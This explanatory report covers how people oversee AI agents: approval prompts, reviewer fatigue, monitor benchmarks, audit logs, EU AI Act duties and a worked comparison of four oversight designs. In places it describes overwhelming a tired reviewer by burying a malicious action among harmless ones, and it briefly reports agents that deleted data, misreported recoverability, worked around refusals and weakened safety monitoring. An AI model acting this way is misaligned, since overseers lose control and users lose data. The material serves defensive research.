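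This explains why the rules added little, but not why they did worse than having no rules. Participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw under "ask" rules, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The "never" rules may have already removed requests that people would have refused, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the 133 approvals are 54% of all 245 overreach actions, still well above 40%. People who have written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

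Firmer rules would have helped most with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, with fewer prompts. The other categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the airport ride the user had asked for. Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the system would offer to allow messages to that recipient only.

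The 53.9% figure understates the automated reviewer's performance. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary actions to the participants, who approved 46% of the overreach actions. If it had refused all ten itself, it would have blocked every case of overreach, along with the three necessary actions.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. They approved only 32% of the other six overreach actions. Participants didn't have their own money or messages at stake, and the categories were coarse, so people using their own accounts might write stricter or more specific rules.

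### Why these participants refused more often

People who approved each action in this experiment stopped 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. Several differences between the two setups could have contributed to the gap.

Differences in session length can't account for most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the commands even early in a session. Yan's session had 18 decisions and took less than two and a half minutes of the participant's attention, whereas some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts.

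The share of bad actions probably mattered more. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so a participant soon had reason to expect another, while a tester saw a single planted command among ordinary prompts. But the share can't be the only factor either, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers faced an even higher one and still refused less often when they saw only a short description.

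The participants also had different tasks. Yan's had no software background, but they didn't need one to understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and judging such requests was their only task. Anthropic's testers were professionals trying to finish coding work, and each prompt interrupted them with a command whose effect they had to work out. Their experience may also have made them quicker to approve a familiar-looking command. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the results.

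Anthropic's figure is safer for planning, at least for coding, because an agent in daily use produces long sessions and few bad actions. The choice of figure greatly changes the rule for irreversible actions. With a 2% chance of error and a 30-second check, a reviewer who catches 59.6% of mistakes is worth consulting when the time lost to a mistake would exceed about 42 minutes. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the threshold is about three hours.

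### A reviewer with limited attention

Extra prompts can make an agent less safe if each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this with a simulation of a tired reviewer, without human participants.

A guard (a combination of fixed rules and a language model) gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer always catches a dangerous action if it is the 25th request, 60% of the time if it is the 45th, and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

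Turan ran this on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled himself, choosing many hard cases, and tried different thresholds.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

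At every capacity, sending all actions to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds of them. Letting the lowest-scoring actions run without review misses a few dangerous ones, but it leaves the reviewer fresher for the others.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% stopped the attack completely until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it offered no more protection than the first guard.

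Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It also depends on the assumption that the reviewer never recovers. If a break restored full attention, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could look at all 125 actions in five batches and miss nothing, so sending everything would be safest. The percentages further depend on a weak guard and on a set in which two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

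Anthropic's study gives some support to the idea that attention declines, and the simulation adds a reason to measure the decline. If a team's reviewers get noticeably worse after 30 prompts, for example, the team could cap the number of prompts per sitting or split them between two people. Without such a measurement, a team can't use the two-thirds figure to set a threshold.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

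An agent that could recognise which actions need permission would not need a schedule or rules for when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten models make this decision. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user says to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, but should ask before deleting it permanently.

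The models' choices depended heavily on how the researcher presented the decision. He gave each model 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including the same options in a different order, a shorter version and an open question without labelled options. The share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the steadiest model, and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The format with the largest effect differed between models, so a developer can't correct for these effects with one standard wording.

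All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. The same 48 scenarios became tasks in a sandbox with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the sandbox version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Whatever the cause, showing a model an action and asking whether it would check first can greatly overestimate how often the deployed agent will check.

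Some of the models' distinctions were sensible. They became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user hadn't asked for the action. Making an action irreversible had a less consistent effect, from 17 points for one model to 63 for another. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. These figures come from a few kinds of situation, and some of the paired scenarios differed in more than the intended feature.

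The scenarios also have no agreed right answers. Three computer science students labelled them and agreed only moderately on when the agent should act. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the majority of students would have stopped, and did not act in 19% to 29% of the cases where the majority would have acted.

The three models that Pochampally tested did far better with written rules. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. This makes Yan's result more of a problem, because most people, given the chance to write a rule, chose to decide later. A written rule also works only if it remains in the agent's context after compaction.

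Even a well-timed question can fail if it is hard to answer. In 227 sandbox runs that ended with a question, the researcher replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the model acted in 117 of 120 cases. After a question about timing, it acted in only a third, because "yes" doesn't specify a time. Each unclear question leads to a second interruption, so an agent should ask for one decision at a time and state exactly what it will do if the answer is yes.

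### What longer runs do to the number of approvals

The experiments above used tasks of a few minutes, but agents are taking on much longer jobs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

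A rough calculation shows how an agent's horizon might be related to the number of approvals, although the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs and the number of approvals depends on its steps. Suppose that one agent has a horizon of one hour and a later one has a horizon of 30 hours, that each hour of human work takes an agent 100 steps, and that any uncorrected error spoils the result. An agent that succeeds half the time at N steps has an error rate of about 0.69/N per step, which is 0.7% for the first agent's 100-step job and 0.023% for the second agent's 3,000-step job. If checks still take 30 seconds and steps still take 10 seconds, the formula gives intervals of 29 and 161 steps between checks.

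| Form of oversight | Decisions in a 100-step job | Decisions in a 3,000-step job |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 100 | 3,000 |
| Approve one step in 20 | 5 | 150 |
| Check at the best interval | 3 | 19 |

The number of periodic checks grows only with the square root of the job's length, because an agent that can manage longer jobs also makes fewer errors per step. If the agent instead needs approval for a fixed share of its actions, the number of approvals grows in proportion to the job's length. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, more than half of the 150 approval requests would reach the reviewer after her chance of catching a dangerous action had fallen to 20%. If the agent finished the 30-hour job in three hours, she would get a request about every 70 seconds.

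The 19 checks are more work than they seem, since each covers 161 steps. At one second per step, she would spend 50 minutes reading in total, compared with under two minutes for the short job. She could read summaries instead, but she may then miss errors, and the formula assumes she finds them all.

The length of job that agents can handle, which METR calls their time horizon, is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 30-hour horizon anywhere from 13 to 69 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, commentator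 Ramez Naam (2026) argues that real work is much harder than the benchmark. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its own research tasks and 41 times Google's.

If Naam is right, agents will need correction on long jobs more often than the horizon suggests, so people should check them more often. The horizon's growth rate matters more for planning approvals. If horizons doubled every six months and users gave agents correspondingly longer jobs, a rule that now produces five prompts per job would produce 20 a year later.

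The number of irreversible actions does not necessarily grow with the number of steps. An agent may release a program only once, whether it took 100 steps or 3,000 to build. If the agent asks for approval only before the release, it asks once in either case.

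## Reviewing the record after the agent has acted

An agent that asks for approval only before a release may take thousands of other steps that nobody sees at the time. If someone later asks why the release contains a certain change, the answer has to come from a record of the run.

### What the record should contain

The harness is the natural place to write the record, because it assembles everything the model reads and runs every tool call.

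| Entry | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word, with any later corrections | What did the user ask for? |
| The credential, rule or approval behind each action | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, result and time | What did the agent do, and did it work? |
| Changes to memory, including every summary from compaction | What information did the model have when it acted? |
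| Each approval, with a copy of what the approver saw | What exactly did this person agree to? |
| An identifier linking each delegated job to the job it came from | Which agent, and which person, started this? |

Developers can easily overlook some of these entries. A tool call without its result shows only that the agent attempted something. Without the compaction summary, the cause of Summer Yue's inbox deletion remains unconfirmed. An approver who saw only "send report.csv to the auditor" did not knowingly approve sending raw invoice rows, so a log entry with just her name and "approved" would be misleading. A harness that tracks origins, as CaMeL does, can also record where each argument came from.

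### A refund that nobody can trace

Suppose that two employees of an online shop each use a support agent, and that both agents pass refunds to the same payments agent. A customer's order receives a surprisingly large refund, and a reviewer finds this log:

| Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Maria | Asks support agent A to settle complaints about late parcels, with refunds of up to $50 |
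| 10:03 | Tom | Asks support agent B to settle complaints about damaged goods, with refunds of up to $500 |
| 10:06 | Support agent A | Reads order 5521; result: nine days late, contents damaged |
| 10:07 | Support agent B | Reads order 5521; result: nine days late, contents damaged |
| 10:09 | Payments agent | Refunds $400 on order 5521 with the shop's payment credential; result: paid; job received from: *blank* |

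The refund exceeded Maria's limit by $350 if agent A ordered it, but was within Tom's limit if agent B did. The log contains both requests and every tool call that reads or changes the order, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether this was overreach. The payments agent uses the same credential for everybody, so the credential doesn't identify which agent ordered the refund. Agent B read the order last, but agent A could have sent its instruction at any time after 10:06. The reviewer would need the missing identifier to tell, and the harness has to record it when one agent hands the job to the other.

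### Summaries and visible reasoning

The payments agent's own account of who ordered the refund would be weak evidence, like the explanation Crane got from the PocketOS agent. A summary at the end of a run has the same weakness. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his data. A reviewer should check the summary against the tool results.

Many agents also display some of their reasoning before they act. This text can help a reviewer decide where to look, for instance if the agent writes that it assumes a volume belongs to staging. But it may leave out what led to the action, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing frontier models, so it is better used as a lead than as proof. Without it, a reviewer can still establish from a good record what the agent did and on whose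 authority, but must infer why from the request and the material the agent had read.

### How well a model can review the record

A full record soon becomes too long to read. The real coding sessions in one recent benchmark average about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 41,000 words, which would take a person nearly three hours to read at 250 words a minute. One solution is to have a language model read the record first and point out the choices a person should check.

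Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built that benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test how well models do this job. A monitor has to find important choices in software work that the user may not know about, and identify the evidence for each. There are three parts, with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the monitor receives a program and its specification, from which the researchers have deleted about five requirements. It has to find the behaviour that the specification now leaves open, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
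- In SilentSwap, the specification is complete, but the researchers have changed five behaviours in the program. One change replaces a score for exact matches with a score for similar meaning.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads the record of a real session up to the moment before the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as a cleanup step that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

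FeedbackTrace is the closest to reviewing an agent's log, since the other two parts concern the finished program.

SilentSwap also shows why passing tests can't replace review. All 500 changes passed the programs' existing tests, but each failed a new test written for the behaviour in question. The researchers selected changes that the existing tests would miss, so this doesn't show how often tests miss such changes in practice. But the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who treated passing tests as proof would have accepted them all.

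Sun and colleagues gave eight models the original material, and then the same material organised with their own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). EBG follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. For a session record, it works as follows:

1. It splits the record into small units, each a paragraph of the agent's response or a tool call with its result, and keeps a reference to the source.
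2. It groups units that belong to the same activity by their role: what the user demanded, what the agent did and how it responded.
3. It sorts these groups by task and separates the current task from earlier ones.

The monitor then reads the organised record and decides what to report. The table gives averages over the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | With EBG |
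|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the unstated behaviour | 35 | 40 |
| SpecGAP | Locating the code responsible | 39 | 48 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining the changes | 41 | 44 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed lines | 41 | 56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision | 42 | 47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one key piece of evidence | 51 | 56 |

With the original record, the monitors cited none of the key evidence in about half of the real sessions. The best result was 61%, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both reached with EBG. Scores on FeedbackTrace and SilentSwap are harder to interpret, because a monitor gets half credit for partly identifying a decision in FeedbackTrace and no credit for its explanations in SilentSwap unless at least four of the five are fully correct.

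EBG helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating changed lines rose from 46 to 67, while its score for explaining the changes stayed at 60. A monitor's report should therefore link to the original entries so the person can check the explanation. Organising the material doesn't always help. Monitors mostly did worse with an existing method that maps which parts of a program call one another than with the original files.

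Monitors are least reliable on the longest records, which are also the hardest for people to read themselves. For three of the models, the share of sessions in which the monitor cited key evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens. EBG raised the 42% figure by about 11 points.

The researchers ran all eight models with reasoning switched off or set low, so a team willing to pay for more reasoning might get better results. But every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision that a user noticed and objected to, so the scores don't cover decisions that users never noticed or measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise in sessions with nothing to report.

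Sun and colleagues also added an EBG-based review to Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it, though five chosen cases can't establish a success rate. One task illustrates how a true statement in a summary ("the checks pass") can hide a problem that is plain in the record. The checks of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the record contained only a reused response, so nobody had tested the live connection.

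### How practitioners use records

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about oversight could choose more than one approach.

| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
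| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The 40.2% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that 40.2% of runs go unwatched. At least ten respondents both intervene and leave agents alone, presumably in different situations. One interviewee, for example, lets the agent work by itself on unit tests inside one folder. Another just hopes the agent does the right thing.

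These users depend most on a good record, but it's unclear how many of them read one. Of all 115 respondents, 73.9% review the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. The survey listed reasoning, logs and sequence of actions as a single option, so some of the 67.0% may read only the reasoning. Among the 107, 42.1% sometimes skip the reasoning or read less of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. One interviewee reads nothing when under a three-hour deadline, and instead tests the result and ships it if it works.

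More than half of respondents (57.9%) nevertheless asked for persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted route or had got around his refusals. A log that lists each refusal next to the tool calls that followed would help him tell. Another interviewee couldn't see what subagents were doing or what instructions they had received, the kind of gap that makes the $400 refund untraceable.

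The participants volunteered through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own habits. They may have overstated their care, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip reading. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used. AgentMonBench's monitors did roughly this, with mixed success.

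### What later review costs and what it can't undo

Reviewing the record afterwards adds almost no delay to a run, because the agent doesn't wait for the reviewer. A reviewer can also compare actions that look harmless on their own. For example, the two halves of the split hotel charge stand out when someone sorts the month's expense claims by hotel and date.

Later review improves controllability only if someone can still reverse the action. Suppose that people can undo an action for W hours, that a reviewer reads the log every T hours, and that she recognises a bad action with probability d. If bad actions happen at random times and T is longer than W, she finds a share of

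d × W/T

in time to undo them. If T is shorter than W, the share is simply d. For a service that delays deletions by 48 hours, a reviewer who recognises half of the bad ones can save 50% of the data by reading the log every day but only 14% by reading it once a week. For an email that has already gone out, W is zero and no review schedule helps. The review interval is therefore a sensitivity point for controllability, but only where the service offers a period for undoing.

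Storage is a minor cost if the harness records each item once. At about four characters per token, a session of 54,000 tokens takes up roughly 216 kilobytes, so a company with 1,000 such sessions a day would accumulate about 79 gigabytes a year. But many harnesses resend the whole conversation at every step. A log that stores each of those requests in full would be about 100 times as large for a run of 200 equal steps, and screenshots would add more.

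Reviewer time costs much more. Reading all 1,000 sessions would take around 2,800 hours a day, or the full working day of about 350 people. A company can instead have people read a small random sample, along with the entries flagged by fixed rules or a monitor. Only the random sample can reveal what the monitor misses.

Full logs also create a privacy problem because they copy whatever the agent reads. For an inbox assistant, that includes messages from people who never agreed to its use. Logs can also capture credentials, and a full log would have included the keys that one of Dhuri's test agents printed. A harness can remove known secrets before it writes an entry, and a company can restrict who reads the log and delete it after a fixed time. Each of these measures may remove something a later reviewer needs, so a company has to weigh auditability against privacy when it decides how much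 detail to keep. One compromise is to keep identifiers, times and approvals longer than message contents. The link missing from the refund log, for example, would contain no customer data.

The agent should have no control over the log. One strong reason is that OpenAI's agents have weakened safety monitoring, in cases the company disclosed in October 2026. The harness can send each entry to a separate store that accepts new entries but gives the agent's credential no permission to change or delete old ones. The services the agent calls can keep their own logs, so a reviewer can compare them with the harness's log. Protection is much weaker when the transcript is on the same disk where the agent runs commands, as in OpenClaw.

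### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, and that how the law treats an agent depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS normally isn't.

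Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications and must support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs for at least six months.

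For most high-risk agents, the law does not specify exactly which fields a log must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and the way people exercise oversight. The refund log supports this argument, since it records the tool calls but not the delegation.

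Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A design that relied entirely on later review would fall short of Article 14, because nobody could interrupt the agent.

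Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties but left the wording of both articles unchanged.

| High-risk system | Articles 12 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

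Some recent work still gives the old date. For instance, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *LAAF* that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Their review of 122 studies is more useful on oversight itself. They found that authors often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the system, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit these duties for Annex I products where other EU law already provides equivalent protection. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies preparing to comply have little technical guidance so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October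 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then, and the one covering logging and human oversight was still in development.

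## A worked evaluation of four designs for one agent

Until the European standard on logging and human oversight appears, a company has to judge for itself whether a design gives people enough control over an agent. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method lets it do this before anyone builds the agent. The hypothetical agent in this example maintains the cloud service behind a company's booking website. It restarts failed servers, installs updates, frees storage and changes configuration, day and night.

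### The utility tree

Each scenario in the tree includes the response that would count as success. The ratings and targets here are assumed. In a real evaluation, the company's architects and managers would agree on them.

| Attribute | Scenario and response | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The agent finds a powerful credential and sends a destructive call with it. The company keeps its data in 99 of 100 cases. | High | High |
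| Controllability | Compaction removes an operator's rule during a long run. The agent still can't break the rule in 99 of 100 cases. | High | Medium |
| Latency | The website fails at 3 a.m. The agent restores it within 15 minutes. | High | Medium |
| Auditability | A reviewer establishes within ten minutes who authorised a change. | Medium | Low |
| Cost | Approvals take no more than two hours of staff time a day. | Medium | Medium |

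Kazman and colleagues use such ratings to decide where an evaluation team should spend its limited time, so the three high-importance scenarios come first.

### Four designs and their results

The company is considering four designs:

- Full approval: a person approves every tool call.
- Classifier: a model checks every call and returns the ones it blocks to the agent with a reason.
- Limited access: a person approves each plan, the agent's credentials cover only the systems in that plan, and the cloud provider delays every deletion by 48 hours.
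- Free action: the agent's calls run without a check.

Under all four designs, an employee also spends an hour a day checking the log for damage that someone can still undo. Under free action, this check is the only oversight.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per day | 4,000 | Assumed |
| Dangerous calls per day | 2 | Assumed |
| Time to review one call | 15 seconds | Assumed |
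| Dangerous calls a person stops | 13.6% | Anthropic's paid testers |
| Dangerous calls the classifier stops | 89% | The same planted commands |
| Harmless calls the classifier blocks | 0.4% | Real calls by Anthropic's employees |
| Dangerous calls the limited credentials block | 80% | Assumed |
| Damage that staff undo | 90%, or 99% with delayed deletion | Assumed |
| Plans per day | 20, at two minutes each | Assumed |
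| Requests for wider access per day | 4, at five minutes each | Assumed |

If c is the share of dangerous calls that a design stops and r is the share of the remaining damage that staff undo, the expected number of irreversible events per day is

2 × (1 − c) × (1 − r).

This is the earlier formula for actions that escape all control, without the term for a person who watches and intervenes, because the agent makes a call about every 22 seconds around the clock and nobody could realistically watch every one.

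| Design | Approval time per day | Harmless calls held up | Dangerous calls that run | Irreversible events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 16.7 hours | None (assumed) | 1.73 | 0.173 |
| Classifier | None | 16 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Limited access | 1 hour | 4 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Free action | None | None | 2.00 | 0.200 |

Over a year, that comes to about 63 irreversible events with full approval, eight with the classifier, one or two with limited access and 73 with free action.

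Full approval takes more than two full-time employees and stops only 0.27 dangerous calls a day, or one for about every 61 hours of reviewing. The real result would probably be worse, because an employee would see 1,920 prompts in an eight-hour shift, and the testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50. People also refuse some harmless calls. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts, which would be 120 a day here, many of them presumably harmless.

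Each day, the classifier stops 1.78 dangerous calls and raises 16 false alarms, most of which require the agent to retry once. On these numbers, there is little reason to prefer free action.

The result for limited access assumes that the plan review stops no dangerous calls, because the plan usually doesn't mention overreach. The design does well mainly because of the delay. If staff could undo only 90% of the damage, as in the other designs, the design would leave 0.040 irreversible events a day, nearly twice as many as the classifier. The two designs leave the same number when staff undo 94.5% of the damage under limited access.

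Adding the delay to the other designs would also cut their irreversible events tenfold, by raising the undone share from 90% to 99%. Replacing the human approver with the classifier cuts them 7.9-fold. Full approval with the delay would leave 0.017 irreversible events a day, slightly fewer than the classifier without the delay.

### The three scenarios

The daily averages don't show how each design handles a particular situation.

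In the first scenario, the agent finds a token with broad permissions, as happened at PocketOS, and uses it to delete a production volume. The company keeps its data in 91.4% of cases with full approval, 98.9% with the classifier and 90% with free action. Limited access reaches 99%, but only because of the delay. The narrow credentials don't help, since the agent is using the token it found instead. The delay also has to cover every way to delete data, including the API. A simpler precaution is to keep powerful tokens where the agent can't read them.

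In the second scenario, an operator tells the agent on Monday to leave the billing database alone until Friday, and compaction drops the instruction on Wednesday. The catch rates above don't apply, since changing that database is dangerous only because of the instruction. With full approval, the employee on duty may never have heard of the instruction. A classifier that reads the operator's messages from the conversation loses the instruction when the agent does. Under free action, someone can find the change in the log only after it happens. Limited access meets the target if someone removes access to the billing database from the agent's credentials until Friday. The classifier design can also meet it, with a fixed rule that denies calls to that database. Both methods enforce only the instructions that someone sets up this way.

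The third scenario reverses the ranking. In it, the night repair takes 60 calls of five seconds each, and waking an engineer takes ten minutes.

| Design | Time to restore the website | Within 15 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 30 minutes | No |
| Classifier | 5 minutes | Usually |
| Limited access | 22 minutes | No |
| Free action | 5 minutes | Yes |

The classifier has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 calls, which normally causes a delay of a few seconds. Limited access fails because the engineer has to wake up, read the plan and grant wider access before the repair starts.

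The company can prepare for this by approving a repair plan in advance, together with an emergency credential that expires after an hour and permits restarts and rollbacks but no deletions. The repair then takes five minutes. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends exact triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that nobody has to debate whether the situation is an emergency. It also recommends backup contacts, full drills twice a year, and copies of the instructions outside the systems that might fail. AWS wrote this for staff who take over from a broken agent, and the booking company needs that procedure as well, since the agent may have caused the failure.

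### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the classifier's 0.022 irreversible events a day and changes a single input in each row.

| Input | Range | Irreversible events per day | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage undone | 50% to 99% | 0.110 to 0.002 | None |
| Dangerous calls stopped | 19% to 93% | 0.162 to 0.014 | None |
| Dangerous calls per day | 1 to 5 | 0.011 to 0.055 | None |
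| False-alarm rate | 0.4% to 8.5% | No change | 16 to 340 harmless calls blocked |
| Calls per day | 2,000 to 8,000 | No change | Full approval would take 8.3 to 33.3 hours |
| Time per review | 5 to 33 seconds | No change | Full approval would take 5.6 to 36.7 hours |

The undone share changes the result most, by a factor of 50, compared with about 12 for the catch rate and five for the number of dangerous calls. This order depends on the ranges, because the formula multiplies its three terms and halving any of them halves the result. If the undone share could only vary between 75% and 95%, it would change the result by a factor of five, less than the catch rate does.

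A gain of the same size also matters more when a control already works well. Raising the undone share from 90% to 99% cuts irreversible events by 90%, while the same nine-point gain for a human approver, from 13.6% to 22.6%, would cut them by only about 10%.

The range for the catch rate comes from published tests of Claude Code's classifier. The classifier caught 19% of the unsafe actions when Ji and colleagues gave an agent deliberately ambiguous requests, and 93% of the attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions.

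The best guide to the number of dangerous calls is a later benchmark from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task with permission prompts switched off, as in the free-action design, and varied how precisely each request described the job. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs that involved managing work items, such as closing issues, but in 77.2% of runs that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Changing a shared system's storage rules, for example, can affect much more than the object the user named. The fivefold range in the table reflects the difference between these rates. The rates themselves are too high to apply to everyday use, because most of the requests were vague and several of the models were small.

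In the same experiment, agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The booking company therefore shouldn't count on the agent to be more careful when the stakes are higher. Naming the target helped far more. When agents acted, they changed the wrong object in 9.6% of runs if the request identified it uniquely and in 75.1% if the request was at its vaguest. A plan that names each server and folder exactly could therefore reduce the number of dangerous calls that the agent makes in the first place. The calculation doesn't include this benefit.

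### Damage that nobody can undo

The 99% figure for limited access is plausible for deletions but not for leaks, because nobody can recall a password or customer list once the agent has sent it out.

*Shall We Approve?* tests undoing as a safeguard. The researchers ran an agent on a file system that shows it what each command changed and leaves it to reverse any damage. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the harm remained in 35.3% of runs, compared with 71.6% for an agent without this system. In 682 other tasks, which included leaked credentials, harm occurred in 21.2% of runs, compared with 19.7% without it. The system brought no benefit in this second group, but the difference is small and the two agents ran in different harnesses, so the result doesn't show that the system made things worse.

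About a quarter of those 682 tasks concerned leaked information or unwanted network connections. That share reflects the benchmark's design, but it is a useful test value for the booking company. If a quarter of the dangerous calls leak something, nobody can reverse a leak, and staff undo the rest of the damage as before, limited access would leave 0.103 irreversible events a day and the classifier 0.072. The ranking of the two designs would reverse, even if the narrow credentials block leaks as often as they block deletions. The company would need to restrict where the agent can send data, or put a classifier in front of outgoing calls.

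### Sensitivity and tradeoff points

For controllability, the sensitivity points are the share of damage that staff can undo, the gate's catch rate, and where the company keeps its tokens and rules. Approval time depends on how many calls wait for a person. Kazman and colleagues recommend testing a design against expected growth. Full approval does badly on this test because doubling the agent's workload adds more than two full-time reviewers.

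Four parameters are tradeoff points.

| Parameter | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that wait for a person | Controllability, if the person catches enough | Approval time, autonomy, night repairs |
| Strictness of the classifier | Fewer dangerous calls run | More harmless calls fail |
| Scope of the credentials | Fewer dangerous calls succeed | Staff handle more access requests, and urgent work waits |
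| Length of the deletion delay | Staff can undo more damage | Storage costs, and data that customers want erased stays longer |

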